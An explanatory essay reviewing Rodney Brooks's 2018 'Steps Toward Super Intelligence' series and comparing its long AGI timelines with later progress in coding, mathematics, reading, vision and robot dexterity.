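# Rodney Brooks's "Steps Toward Super Intelligence" and how its forecasts have held up

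## What the four essays argued and why they expected centuries

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist and an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the artificial intelligence laboratory and its successor for ten years. In the mid-1980s he developed behavior-based robotics, which builds a robot out of many simple reactions instead of a detailed internal model of the world. He later co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 15 July 2018 he published "Steps Toward Super Intelligence" on his blog, a long essay on what researchers would have to solve before a machine could match a person. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Super intelligence means AI well beyond the human level. Brooks thought AGI alone would probably take hundreds of years.

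The essay has four parts. In "How We Got Here", Brooks describes four approaches to AI that researchers have tried since the 1950s. In "Beyond the Turing Test", he proposes replacing the Turing test with two jobs, looking after an old person at home and planning a hospital ward. A machine passes the Turing test if people who exchange written messages with it take it for a human. In "Hard Things Today", he lists seven things that AI could hardly do in 2018, including seeing, handling objects, reading a book and writing a program. In "Things to Work on Now", he sets four research goals, each matched to what a child of a certain age can do.

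In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks explains that the title is a homage to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. Minsky had divided the subject into search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning) and induction. By 2018 pattern recognition and learning had outgrown search, and Brooks acknowledged that his own list might become just as dated. In a lecture at Oxford a few months later, Brooks (2018) gave a more personal motive. He disagreed with people who warned that super intelligence would kill everyone, but wondered whether he was just being a grumpy old man, so he set out to ask what it would take to build a super intelligence.

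### Four approaches, and a child for comparison

Brooks dates symbolic AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A programmer writes down knowledge as relations between symbols (every cat is a mammal, Fluffy is a cat) and the program draws conclusions (Fluffy is a mammal). Brooks sees composition as the strength of this approach, because one part of the program can use the results of another when both use the same symbols. The weakness is grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The program would run just as well if someone replaced "cat" with "g0537". In many working systems a person supplies the connection. For example, a person using a search engine types the query, looks over the results and chooses the page that fits, so one might say that the user supplies all the intelligence.

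According to Brooks, neural networks have fallen out of favor and returned several times since the 1950s. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between zero and one, often with the function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Engineers show the network millions of labelled images. When it gets one wrong, an algorithm called back-propagation adjusts the weights layer by layer. The slope of the function, f(x)(1 − f(x)), helps determine how much each weight changes. In the 1980s the practical limit was two or three layers. After 2006 researchers managed twelve or more, hence the name deep learning.

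Brooks rates these networks as the best way to get from raw perception to a symbol such as "cat". He also writes that they "suck" at spatial understanding and that there is no way to feed their output symbols back in. The claim about feeding symbols back in has held up poorly, because a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text, does this constantly. It generates a piece of a word, adds it to the text, and uses the lengthened text as input for the next piece.

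What Brooks calls traditional robotics began around 1968, with machines that used cameras to build a geometric model of their surroundings and then planned a route or movement. Its great practical success is simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot draws a map while working out where it is on that map. Brooks and Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Toulouse, independently found an important step in 1984. When a robot recognizes a landmark it has passed before, it can work back through its observations and reduce the errors that have built up in between. Self-driving cars and drones depend on methods developed from this work. Coordinates combine easily and precisely, but they carry little meaning. A map can show where an obstacle is without identifying it as a chair.

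Brooks also lists his own invention, behavior-based robotics, and concedes that doing so shows some lack of humility. He noticed that insects get around very well with few neurons, and concluded that evolution had probably started with direct links between perception and action. A behavior-based robot runs many such links at once and settles conflicts between them by rough rules. It reacts within milliseconds. Of the four designs, Brooks credits only this one with an ongoing existence, because the others mostly process one input and stop. By 2018 more than 20 million of these robots were in people's homes. However, they cannot rework a whole plan as symbolic systems can, and they have few symbols to reason with.

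Brooks scored the approaches from one to three on various abilities. Each totaled eight or nine points, against 600 for a human child, and he added that he had probably been too generous to the machines. He picked all the numbers himself, and the 600 is a joke given the three-point scale, but it conveys how far he thought the field had to go.

Brooks thought other people misjudged how far AI had to go partly because they confuse performance, which is doing well on one task, with competence, the general ability that such a result would imply in a person. His example is a photograph that a Google program captioned in 2014 as "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". A person who could write that caption would also know roughly how far one can throw a Frisbee, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The program had none of this knowledge, because it had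 learned only a mapping from colored pixels to strings of words. The distinction is useful because one can test for competence by asking a system such related questions.

### The case for hundreds of years

Brooks bases his timeline on a comparison with other problems that have taken a very long time. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already commercial products, but detection took another 48 years. For more than sixty years, people have predicted that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, even though the prospect of turning lead into gold motivated the work. P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, was still open in 2018 after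 47 years, though it requires only thought and no engineering. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than fusion, chemistry or detecting gravitational waves, so he expects it to take hundreds of years, perhaps two hundred, perhaps five hundred, perhaps more.

Brooks picked these cases because they were slow. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could pick powered flight, which arrived within a decade of eminent scientists calling it impossible. The list shows that some problems take a century to solve. To show that AI is one of them, Brooks needs a reason specific to AI.

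P versus NP, Brooks's example, is the purest case of a problem that only needs thinking. Raw Story, in *'God help us'* (2026), reported on 23 November that no one had solved it and that most researchers still believed P and NP to be different. In October, models from OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of that belief, and the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams said his colleagues should take P = NP a little more seriously. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and the communities around the proof checker Lean certified it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the Riemann hypothesis the most classical and compelling of its prize problems, which also include P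 versus NP. P versus NP is still open, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved after 167 years, so a problem's age has turned out to be a poor guide to how much longer it will stay unsolved.

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks gives a reason specific to AI: he thinks the field lacks at least a hundred advances as important as the Wright brothers' control of aircraft in the air. He is answering people who kept telling him that he might be the Lord Kelvin of AI. Kelvin and others dismissed heavier-than-air flight less than a decade before the Wrights flew, and these people suggested that Brooks had likewise missed a change of perspective, deep learning. Brooks replies that Kelvin's generation probably had nearly everything it needed, because wings and engines were already good enough and the Wrights added control.

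If that is right, the Kelvin comparison fails. But Brooks does not list the hundred, and even a correct count would not produce a date. He has since estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. At that rate, a hundred ideas would take one to two thousand years if researchers worked on them one after another, but perhaps only twenty if they could work on all of them at once. "Hundreds of years" falls between those figures, and his argument does not determine where. The count also does not account for a single method that supplies dozens of the missing pieces together. In 2018, Brooks was fairly confident that most researchers did not yet know of whatever might overturn his predictions, and that it was not among the hot topics of the day. Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the key paper behind LLMs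 had appeared in June 2017. He was half right, because the paper was not yet famous but belonged to deep learning, the hottest topic at the time.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a post from May 2019, Brooks made another argument for a long timeline. A machine with human-level abilities could drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was by then talking of 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and probably much further. The logic holds as long as AGI includes driving, but the number is a problem because Urmson was describing how slowly driverless cars would spread across the roads. A reader pointed out in the comments that Urmson also expected the first small deployments within five years. Brooks fairly replied that those cars would be limited in where they could drive, but the time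 a product needs to spread still differs from the time researchers need to make it work.

### The dated forecasts and how Brooks scores them

On 1 January 2018, six months before the essay, Brooks published tables of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, reprints them. Three bear directly on general intelligence. Brooks predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, for which no day repeats another, would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He also predicted that a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them, would not appear in his lifetime, which for scoring purposes means not before 2050.

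A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event comes fifty years later or never. Brooks acknowledges that he now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet still expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His forecasts about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old work the same way, but they are also harder to judge because he attached no test to any of them. People could argue for years about whether a system has a "real idea" of its own existence.

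Brooks also scores his own forecasts, sometimes generously. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as that thing, while admitting that he had no idea it would be LLMs. But LLMs are neural networks with many layers, which makes them a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge would not count them as something beyond it.

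Brooks also has a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what their makers promised. In January 2018 he said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers around San Francisco without drivers. Brooks still considers his prediction accurate because people help the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that riders have left open.

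Waymo's cars do depend on human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of them asked for a human check at dark traffic lights that the requests backed up and stationary cars blocked intersections. But a passenger who asks for a ride and gets one from an empty car would probably call it driverless, so the human help may not be enough to make Brooks's forecast correct. Brooks does not always rule in his own favor. For a separate forecast, that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he agreed to count services with remote helpers. He still expects to be right, since Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026.

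### What other forecasters expected

Reports often attribute the year 2200 to Brooks, and he confirmed that he gave it. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked the AI researchers and entrepreneurs he interviewed for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 percent likely. Eighteen answered and five declined. Brooks answered 2200, but later wished he had said 2300 and was using that year in his talks. The average answer was 2099, or about 2093 without Brooks, who thought he might have skewed it a little. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called that nonsense and said machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029.

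Forecasts have since moved a long way, almost all toward faster progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. In the starkest case, mathematics, more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one on the Clay list. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, came less than two years later. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

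These forecasts mostly concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue over a short period, and they do not cover a robot as attentive as a dog. They are still evidence against assuming by default that progress will stay slow, as Brooks encourages the reader to do by listing stubborn problems.

Even the cautious forecasts in the current debate fall long before 2200. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029 above 50 percent. Erdil, the more skeptical of the two, put it at about 20 percent. He doubts that AI systems could speed up their own research by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and data. His median for full automation is 2040. Eight years earlier, in the Oxford lecture,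 Brooks had called that same year, then the survey median for AGI, very optimistic. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had just shortened his own forecast from the better part of a decade to 2030 or sooner. These are only three people connected to one podcast, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds. A research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. He counts about sixty years of research from the first computational model of a neuron, in 1943, to modern neural networks. Hype can build in months, but deployment at scale takes twenty years or more even for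 software, which costs nothing to copy. Programmers began Linux, the free operating system, in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. Reshaping the whole economy, he says, has always taken more than fifty years of deployment at scale.

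A reader asked in the comments whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that the reader was wrong, that he was making the same "this time is different" mistake as people in every one of the essay's examples, and that he wanted to be alive at a special moment.

That diagnoses the reader's motives but leaves the question of speed open. Brooks's own records contain a counterexample. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38 percent a year in very demanding hardware, which Brooks says he did not foresee. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Brooks's view on the reshaping of the economy has held up better so far. Todd, who thinks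 nearly everyone has underestimated AI, also finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

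## Programming, reading and planning since 2018

Brooks was most pessimistic about programming, which has since become one of AI's strongest areas. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he asked how far AI was from reading, debugging and improving code and writing new code, and answered that it was "not even in the same galaxy". He admitted that he was having a little fun with the subject, but he also ran a small experiment that shows what he thought understanding a program required.

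### A one-line program without its names

Brooks wrote a routine in the programming language C that reverses a linked list. Each item in the list holds the memory address of the next, and the last holds a null value that marks the end. He then replaced every descriptive name with a single letter, which changed the working part from `temp=(address *)*list, *list=(address)rev, rev=list, list=temp` to `e=(a*)*c, *c=(a)d, d=c, c=e`.

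With the names in place, one can follow it. `list` is the part still to do, `rev` is the part already reversed, and `temp` is a note of where to go next. On each pass the routine saves the address of the following item in `temp`, points the current item back at `rev`, makes the current item the new `rev`, and moves `list` on to the saved address. Without the note in `temp`, it would lose the rest of the list as soon as it turned the first item around. A list of three items, A, B and C, goes like this:

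| | Reversed so far (`rev`) | Still to do (`list`) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | A → B → C |
| After pass 1 | A | B → C |
| After pass 2 | B → A | C |
| After pass 3 | C → B → A | nothing |

Both versions run identically, but the names affect how people read them. Brooks sent the nameless version to two colleagues who were used to reading other people's code. One drew diagrams, then compiled the routine and crashed it repeatedly, and guessed that it was walking down a linked list. The other noticed that `e` was only a temporary store and that the routine destroyed the list as it ran, guessed that it was reversing the list, and checked the guess on paper. When Brooks gave them the version with names, both said it was straightforward.

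Brooks concluded that names and comments carry much of a program's meaning, even though the machine ignores them. A reader can see from the logic what happens to the memory, but rarely what the programmer wanted. Earlier AI systems for debugging had mostly treated names as anonymous symbols, as a compiler does.

Brooks then tested himself on a second piece of code, a short procedure from TextEdit, the Macintosh text editor. In a few minutes he worked out that it decides which of two text encodings should come first in a list, and that the comment above it was slightly misleading. He guaranteed that no AI program of the day could deduce as much. However, he was partly guessing, as people do when they read code, and he wrongly concluded that encodings with a single byte per character always come first. The code and its comment put Unicode at the top, and Unicode characters often need several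 bytes.

Brooks's point about names helps explain why language models are good at this. They learn from names and comments as well as code, because all of it is text. His two snippets would be a poor test of a current model, though, because he published them with full explanations in 2018 and models train on web text. Long tasks on unfamiliar programs are better evidence.

### What coding models can do now

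METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarizes this ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes much faster. To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

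In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. These lengths are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

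Brooks also asked for systems that improve existing code. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks. Brooks was right that no system could do this in 2018, but he badly misjudged how far off it was.

### Productivity as a test

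Brooks was sure that no such system existed in 2018 because a tool that could understand either version of his routine would already be in every programmer's editor. Productivity, he wrote, would be "through the roof". Coding assistants are now a standard feature of the common editors, but whether productivity has risen that much depends on what one measures.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) did double per developer, and the share later reversed did not rise. But developers ordered to produce more changes may produce smaller ones. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30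 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Even when code is written faster, someone still has to review it and decide what is worth releasing.

Better models seem to keep making people faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one model with another, so it does not show how much either helps someone who had no AI before.

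Brooks has partly revised his view of coding assistants. When he first tried ChatGPT, he wanted to move a compiler to Apple's new M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for library calls that looked right but did not exist. In his January 2026 scorecard, he writes that coding assistants have since made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". He presents them as an example of what LLMs can do once developers constrain them with controls. Code is well suited to this because a computer can check much of it automatically. The calls ChatGPT invented for Brooks, for example, failed as soon as he tried to build the program.

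The word "narrow" is hard to reconcile with what Brooks wrote in 2018, when he used programming to illustrate human forms of intelligence and said that real programmers rely on spatial models and on simulating the world in their heads. Either a system that programs well has acquired something broad, or programming doesn't require all that and is a weaker sign of general intelligence than he thought.

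### Can AI improve itself?

Brooks discussed programming because some people fear that a super intelligence will rewrite its own code, grow exponentially smarter and kill everyone. He pointed out that an AI system rests on millions of lines of code, written in several languages by many authors, and that some of it is ugly. There are also limits in principle, since Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Programmers get by with rules of thumb, experiments and mental simulation, and a machine would need the same skills. Brooks concluded that a system that cannot understand its own code cannot improve itself by rewriting it.

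That conclusion still holds, but it no longer rules much out, because AI systems can now read and rewrite large programs. Turing's result does not support Brooks's argument either, since humans write programs despite it. A better objection is that code is only part of what makes an AI system good. Most of a language model's ability comes from training, so improving one requires deciding which experiments to run on the data and the training method, and what to conclude from them.

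*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments, and a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The eight research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent but designed their experiments without AI help, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard. Models and experts both had up to 40 hours on one processor. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 counted as twice as efficient.

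Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they reach good results much sooner. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have improved more slowly, doubling steadily about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback, which much research does not.

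They gave each model its research problem, so they did not test whether it could choose a good one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing this by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and an estimated 77 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

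Further evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR examined how much AI speeds up research. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

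So AI is already helping to build better AI, with people in charge. This does not prove that runaway self-improvement is coming, but anyone who doubts it now needs a reason other than Brooks's, such as Ege Erdil's point that a fixed stock of computers and data would hold the process back.

### Reading and common sense

Brooks thought reading a book was hard for a machine because writers leave out whatever they expect the reader to know. He took his examples from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus of New York University, who ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. Someone who reads that a person pulled a pin out of a carrot and "it had a hole" knows at once that "it" is the carrot. In Brooks's account, common sense narrows a sentence's possible meanings to the plausible ones, and then to the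 probable ones.

He granted that deep learning systems had picked up a little of this. But he complained that a person usually had to interpret a network's output before it counted as common sense, so a program could not combine it with other knowledge. Google and Bing could already translate "working" with one German verb for a telephone and another for an electrician, but Google's program still failed on longer passages whose meaning depended on several sentences.

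Current chatbots easily answer the questions about the salad and the carrot, and they can also handle the six that Brooks attached to the Frisbee photograph. Besides the three about throwing, eating and babies, he asked what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how many people play at once, and whether today's weather is suitable. Only the weather question requires current information, and a chatbot can examine a photograph or search for a forecast. Brooks offered these questions as a test of competence, so the chatbots' success is some evidence of it, but that evidence is limited because all the questions have been in print for years.

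Brooks remains unconvinced. He writes that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer rather than answering the question, and he points to lawyers and judges who have filed documents citing precedents that an LLM made up. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the output, but they show that the models are unreliable, not that they lack common sense about carrots.

Judging what they have read is harder for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on METR's latest tests. In one test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers have no answer key for checking such arguments, which also makes it harder to train models to score them better.

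### The MIT degree and what exams measure

Brooks imagined people hearing that an AI program had beaten MIT undergraduates at freshman calculus and expecting one to complete an MIT degree before too long. He was "supremely confident" that this would take more than fifty years. He then revealed that Jim Slagle had written the calculus program for his doctorate in 1961. More than fifty years had already passed by 2018 without a program earning a degree, so the remark is not a forecast for 2068.

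He did mean the warning behind it. When a program passes a Japanese college entrance exam or an eighth-grade science test, he wrote, nobody should expect it to pass the next few exams soon. That warning has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is far beyond any undergraduate course. A degree takes more than mathematics, but the calculus exam is no longer an isolated success.

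Brooks's objection to the exams themselves has held up better. Examiners design exams for people, and they don't need to test a whole subject because a student who passes in the ordinary way almost certainly understands the rest of it. That assumption may fail for a machine, and it is weaker even for students when teachers teach to the test.

METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task was therefore a poor guide to whether it could do another. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. It found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and exams are very tidy tasks.

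### A ward that nobody has designed before

Brooks's services planner, the program without a body from Part II of the essay, avoids the problem with exams because it has to do a whole job. Its assignment is to design a dialysis ward. The clients talk to it and send it documents. It replies with a floor plan, an equipment list, staffing needs and an account of how people will behave in the building, then argues with the clients about changes.

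Most of the difficulty comes from needs the clients don't mention. The planner has to anticipate that relatives will get bored in waiting rooms, and that snacks must suit patients who are about to have dialysis. It has to plan for days when bad traffic delays several patients at once, since missing a session can be fatal. Cleaners, emergency teams and new machines all need a way through. When the hospital tries to cut costs, the planner must know which features to defend, and it must also be able to explain its choices to an insurance company.

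Brooks also asks us to assume that nobody has ever designed a dialysis ward. He was answering people who would train a network on thousands of existing wards. The ward represents any task that is new to humanity, and he notes that military officers get assignments on this scale in unexpected conflicts. The condition also makes the test hard to run as written, because dialysis wards do exist and LLMs have been trained on text about them. A fair version would need a kind of facility that nobody has designed.

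A reader objected in the comments that people don't manage this either. They often design new things badly, learn from the first attempt and improve the next one, so a program that got everything right the first time would already be a super intelligence.

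## Seeing, handling objects and caring for people since 2018

Brooks's other test case, the eldercare worker, is a robot that moves in with an ageing man named Rodney and stays for ten or twenty years so that he can go on living at home. Brooks starts with recognizing people. The robot has to know Rodney's relatives, his friends and the regular repairman, and it has to tell a delivery driver from someone who should not come in. It has to do this without always getting a full view of a face. If someone goes into the next room and a person in similar clothes comes out a minute later, it should infer that they are the same person. It should also learn what never changes about a person, unlike Brooks's bank machine, which for thirty years had asked him at every visit whether he wanted to use Spanish, though he never had.

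As Rodney gets frailer, the job becomes more physical. At first the robot tidies up, and has to put used tissues in the bin but not socks. Later it cooks, steadies him in the bathroom and perhaps wipes him. Brooks thinks that helping him in and out of bed could put off a move to a care home for years, because people often have to leave home once they can't do this alone. Lifting him is hard for a robot because he is easy to injure, he may be confused, and he and the robot have to adjust to each other's movements in a split second.

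One morning the robot notices that Rodney's pajamas are wet, and Rodney asks it not to tell his children or doctor. Brooks expects early robots to follow a fixed rule and to seem inhuman at times. A robot as intelligent as a person would have to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision. Language models have made this part of the job much easier since 2018. A chatbot can set out the reasons for and against telling the children, and it can often guess the word that someone is struggling to find. Seeing and handling objects have been harder to solve.

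### Seeing

When Rodney asks for "the red thing over there", the robot needs color constancy, the ability to see an object as the same color in different light. A camera records only the light that reaches it, so a red object in shadow may not produce red pixels. Brooks illustrates this with a picture by Ted Adelson of MIT, in which a green cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square in full light and a light square in the shadow are exactly the same shade of gray on the page, but people see one as black and the other as white. The human visual system corrects for the shadow and the darker squares nearby, so people misjudge the printed shades but correctly see which square of the board is dark and which is light.

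Brooks did not expect deep learning systems to acquire this ability by chance, because training images carry no color labels for small patches. He also described a stop sign with a few pieces of black and white tape on it, which Senator Tom Carper displayed at a hearing in June 2018. A vision system for self-driving cars had mistaken it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Stop signs are red, unlike speed limit signs, so the system was not using color as a person would. But someone had placed the tape carefully, so we cannot infer from this example how often such a system misreads an ordinary sign.

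In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks sets the goal of matching a two-year-old's object recognition. A two-year-old recognizes a chair with the wrong number of legs, or one made for a doll, because she sees what it is for. She can also see that a rock would do as a seat. During a public talk, Brooks held up one of his keys, which a two-year-old girl in the audience had never seen, and asked her what it was. She answered "a key" with a little scorn. A child who has seen one giraffe, even as a drawing or a stuffed toy, will then recognize giraffes in every other form.

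Current models easily name giraffes and odd chairs, but they have learned from an enormous number of pictures, so their success is weak evidence of whether they can learn from a single example. A fair test would use an animal missing from the training data. The model would see it once, perhaps as a toy, and then have to find it in a photograph.

*BabyVision* (2026) compares models with young children on more basic skills. It has 388 questions of 22 kinds, such as counting blocks or following a line through intersections, and language helps little with them. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that only Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the toddlers in the first tests, and it was well behind six-year-olds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. No model scored above 20.5 percent at counting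 blocks, while people scored 100 percent.

Those results date from January 2026, when the best model that anyone could download scored 22.2 percent. By June, another downloadable model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached 68.5 percent, according to LLM Stats. Some of the remaining errors may come from having to answer in words, since a line is easier to trace than to describe. *BabyVision* therefore has a second version in which models answer by making an image.

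Brooks would probably not accept any of these scores as proof. He wants people to judge a system after spending a long time with it, and questions about lines and blocks don't test whether it knows what a chair is for. But a threefold rise in five months suggests that basic visual skills were closer than he thought.

### Hands

Robot hands have changed much less. When Brooks began programming robot arms at Stanford in 1977, each hand had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. The hand his company was selling in 2017 had the same basic mechanism, plus a camera. By 2018 warehouse robots could bring the right shelf to a worker, but a person still had to pick out the item and pack it. Robots were even worse at handling anything floppy, such as cloth, meat or the body of a person who needed help getting into bed.

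Brooks also mentions the cheap plastic grabber that people use to reach high shelves. It has only two fingers and one motion, but a person using it is more dexterous than any robot hand ever made. Better fingers alone would not solve the problem, because much of the skill lies in how a person controls them.

Brooks's goal for robot hands is the dexterity of a six-year-old. A child that age judges whether she needs one hand, two hands, or both arms and her belly before she touches an unfamiliar object, and she shapes her hand while reaching. She can tie her shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, fold clothes roughly and pick up a cat safely. An eldercare robot would need most of these skills and the strength to lift an adult. According to Brooks, no robot in 2018 could do any of this in a new place with new objects.

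In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles. The suction cups bend to fit a surface, and packaging companies choose plastics that suit the cups. Hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly. In 2018 he forecast that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He now also predicts that the hands on working robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Both forecasts could come true, but only with very fast progress between 2036 and 2040.

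### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Many companies now build humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots and promise that they will take over human jobs without any change to the workplace. Tesla and Figure have chosen to train theirs with video. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do chores such as folding a T-shirt. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that video is the wrong data because it leaves out touch.

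Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about a thousand at each fingertip.

Defenders of the video approach can point to speech recognition, image labeling and language models, which all improved rapidly once engineers trained networks on huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers first prepared that data with methods specific to each field. Speech systems, for example, usually split sound into frequency bands, using techniques telephone engineers developed while working out which parts of a signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch.

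Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most robot learning produces a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's current action. People often seem to follow a plan instead, using touch to adjust it as they go. He bases this on his own experience and some research on touch, so this argument is more tentative than the one about data.

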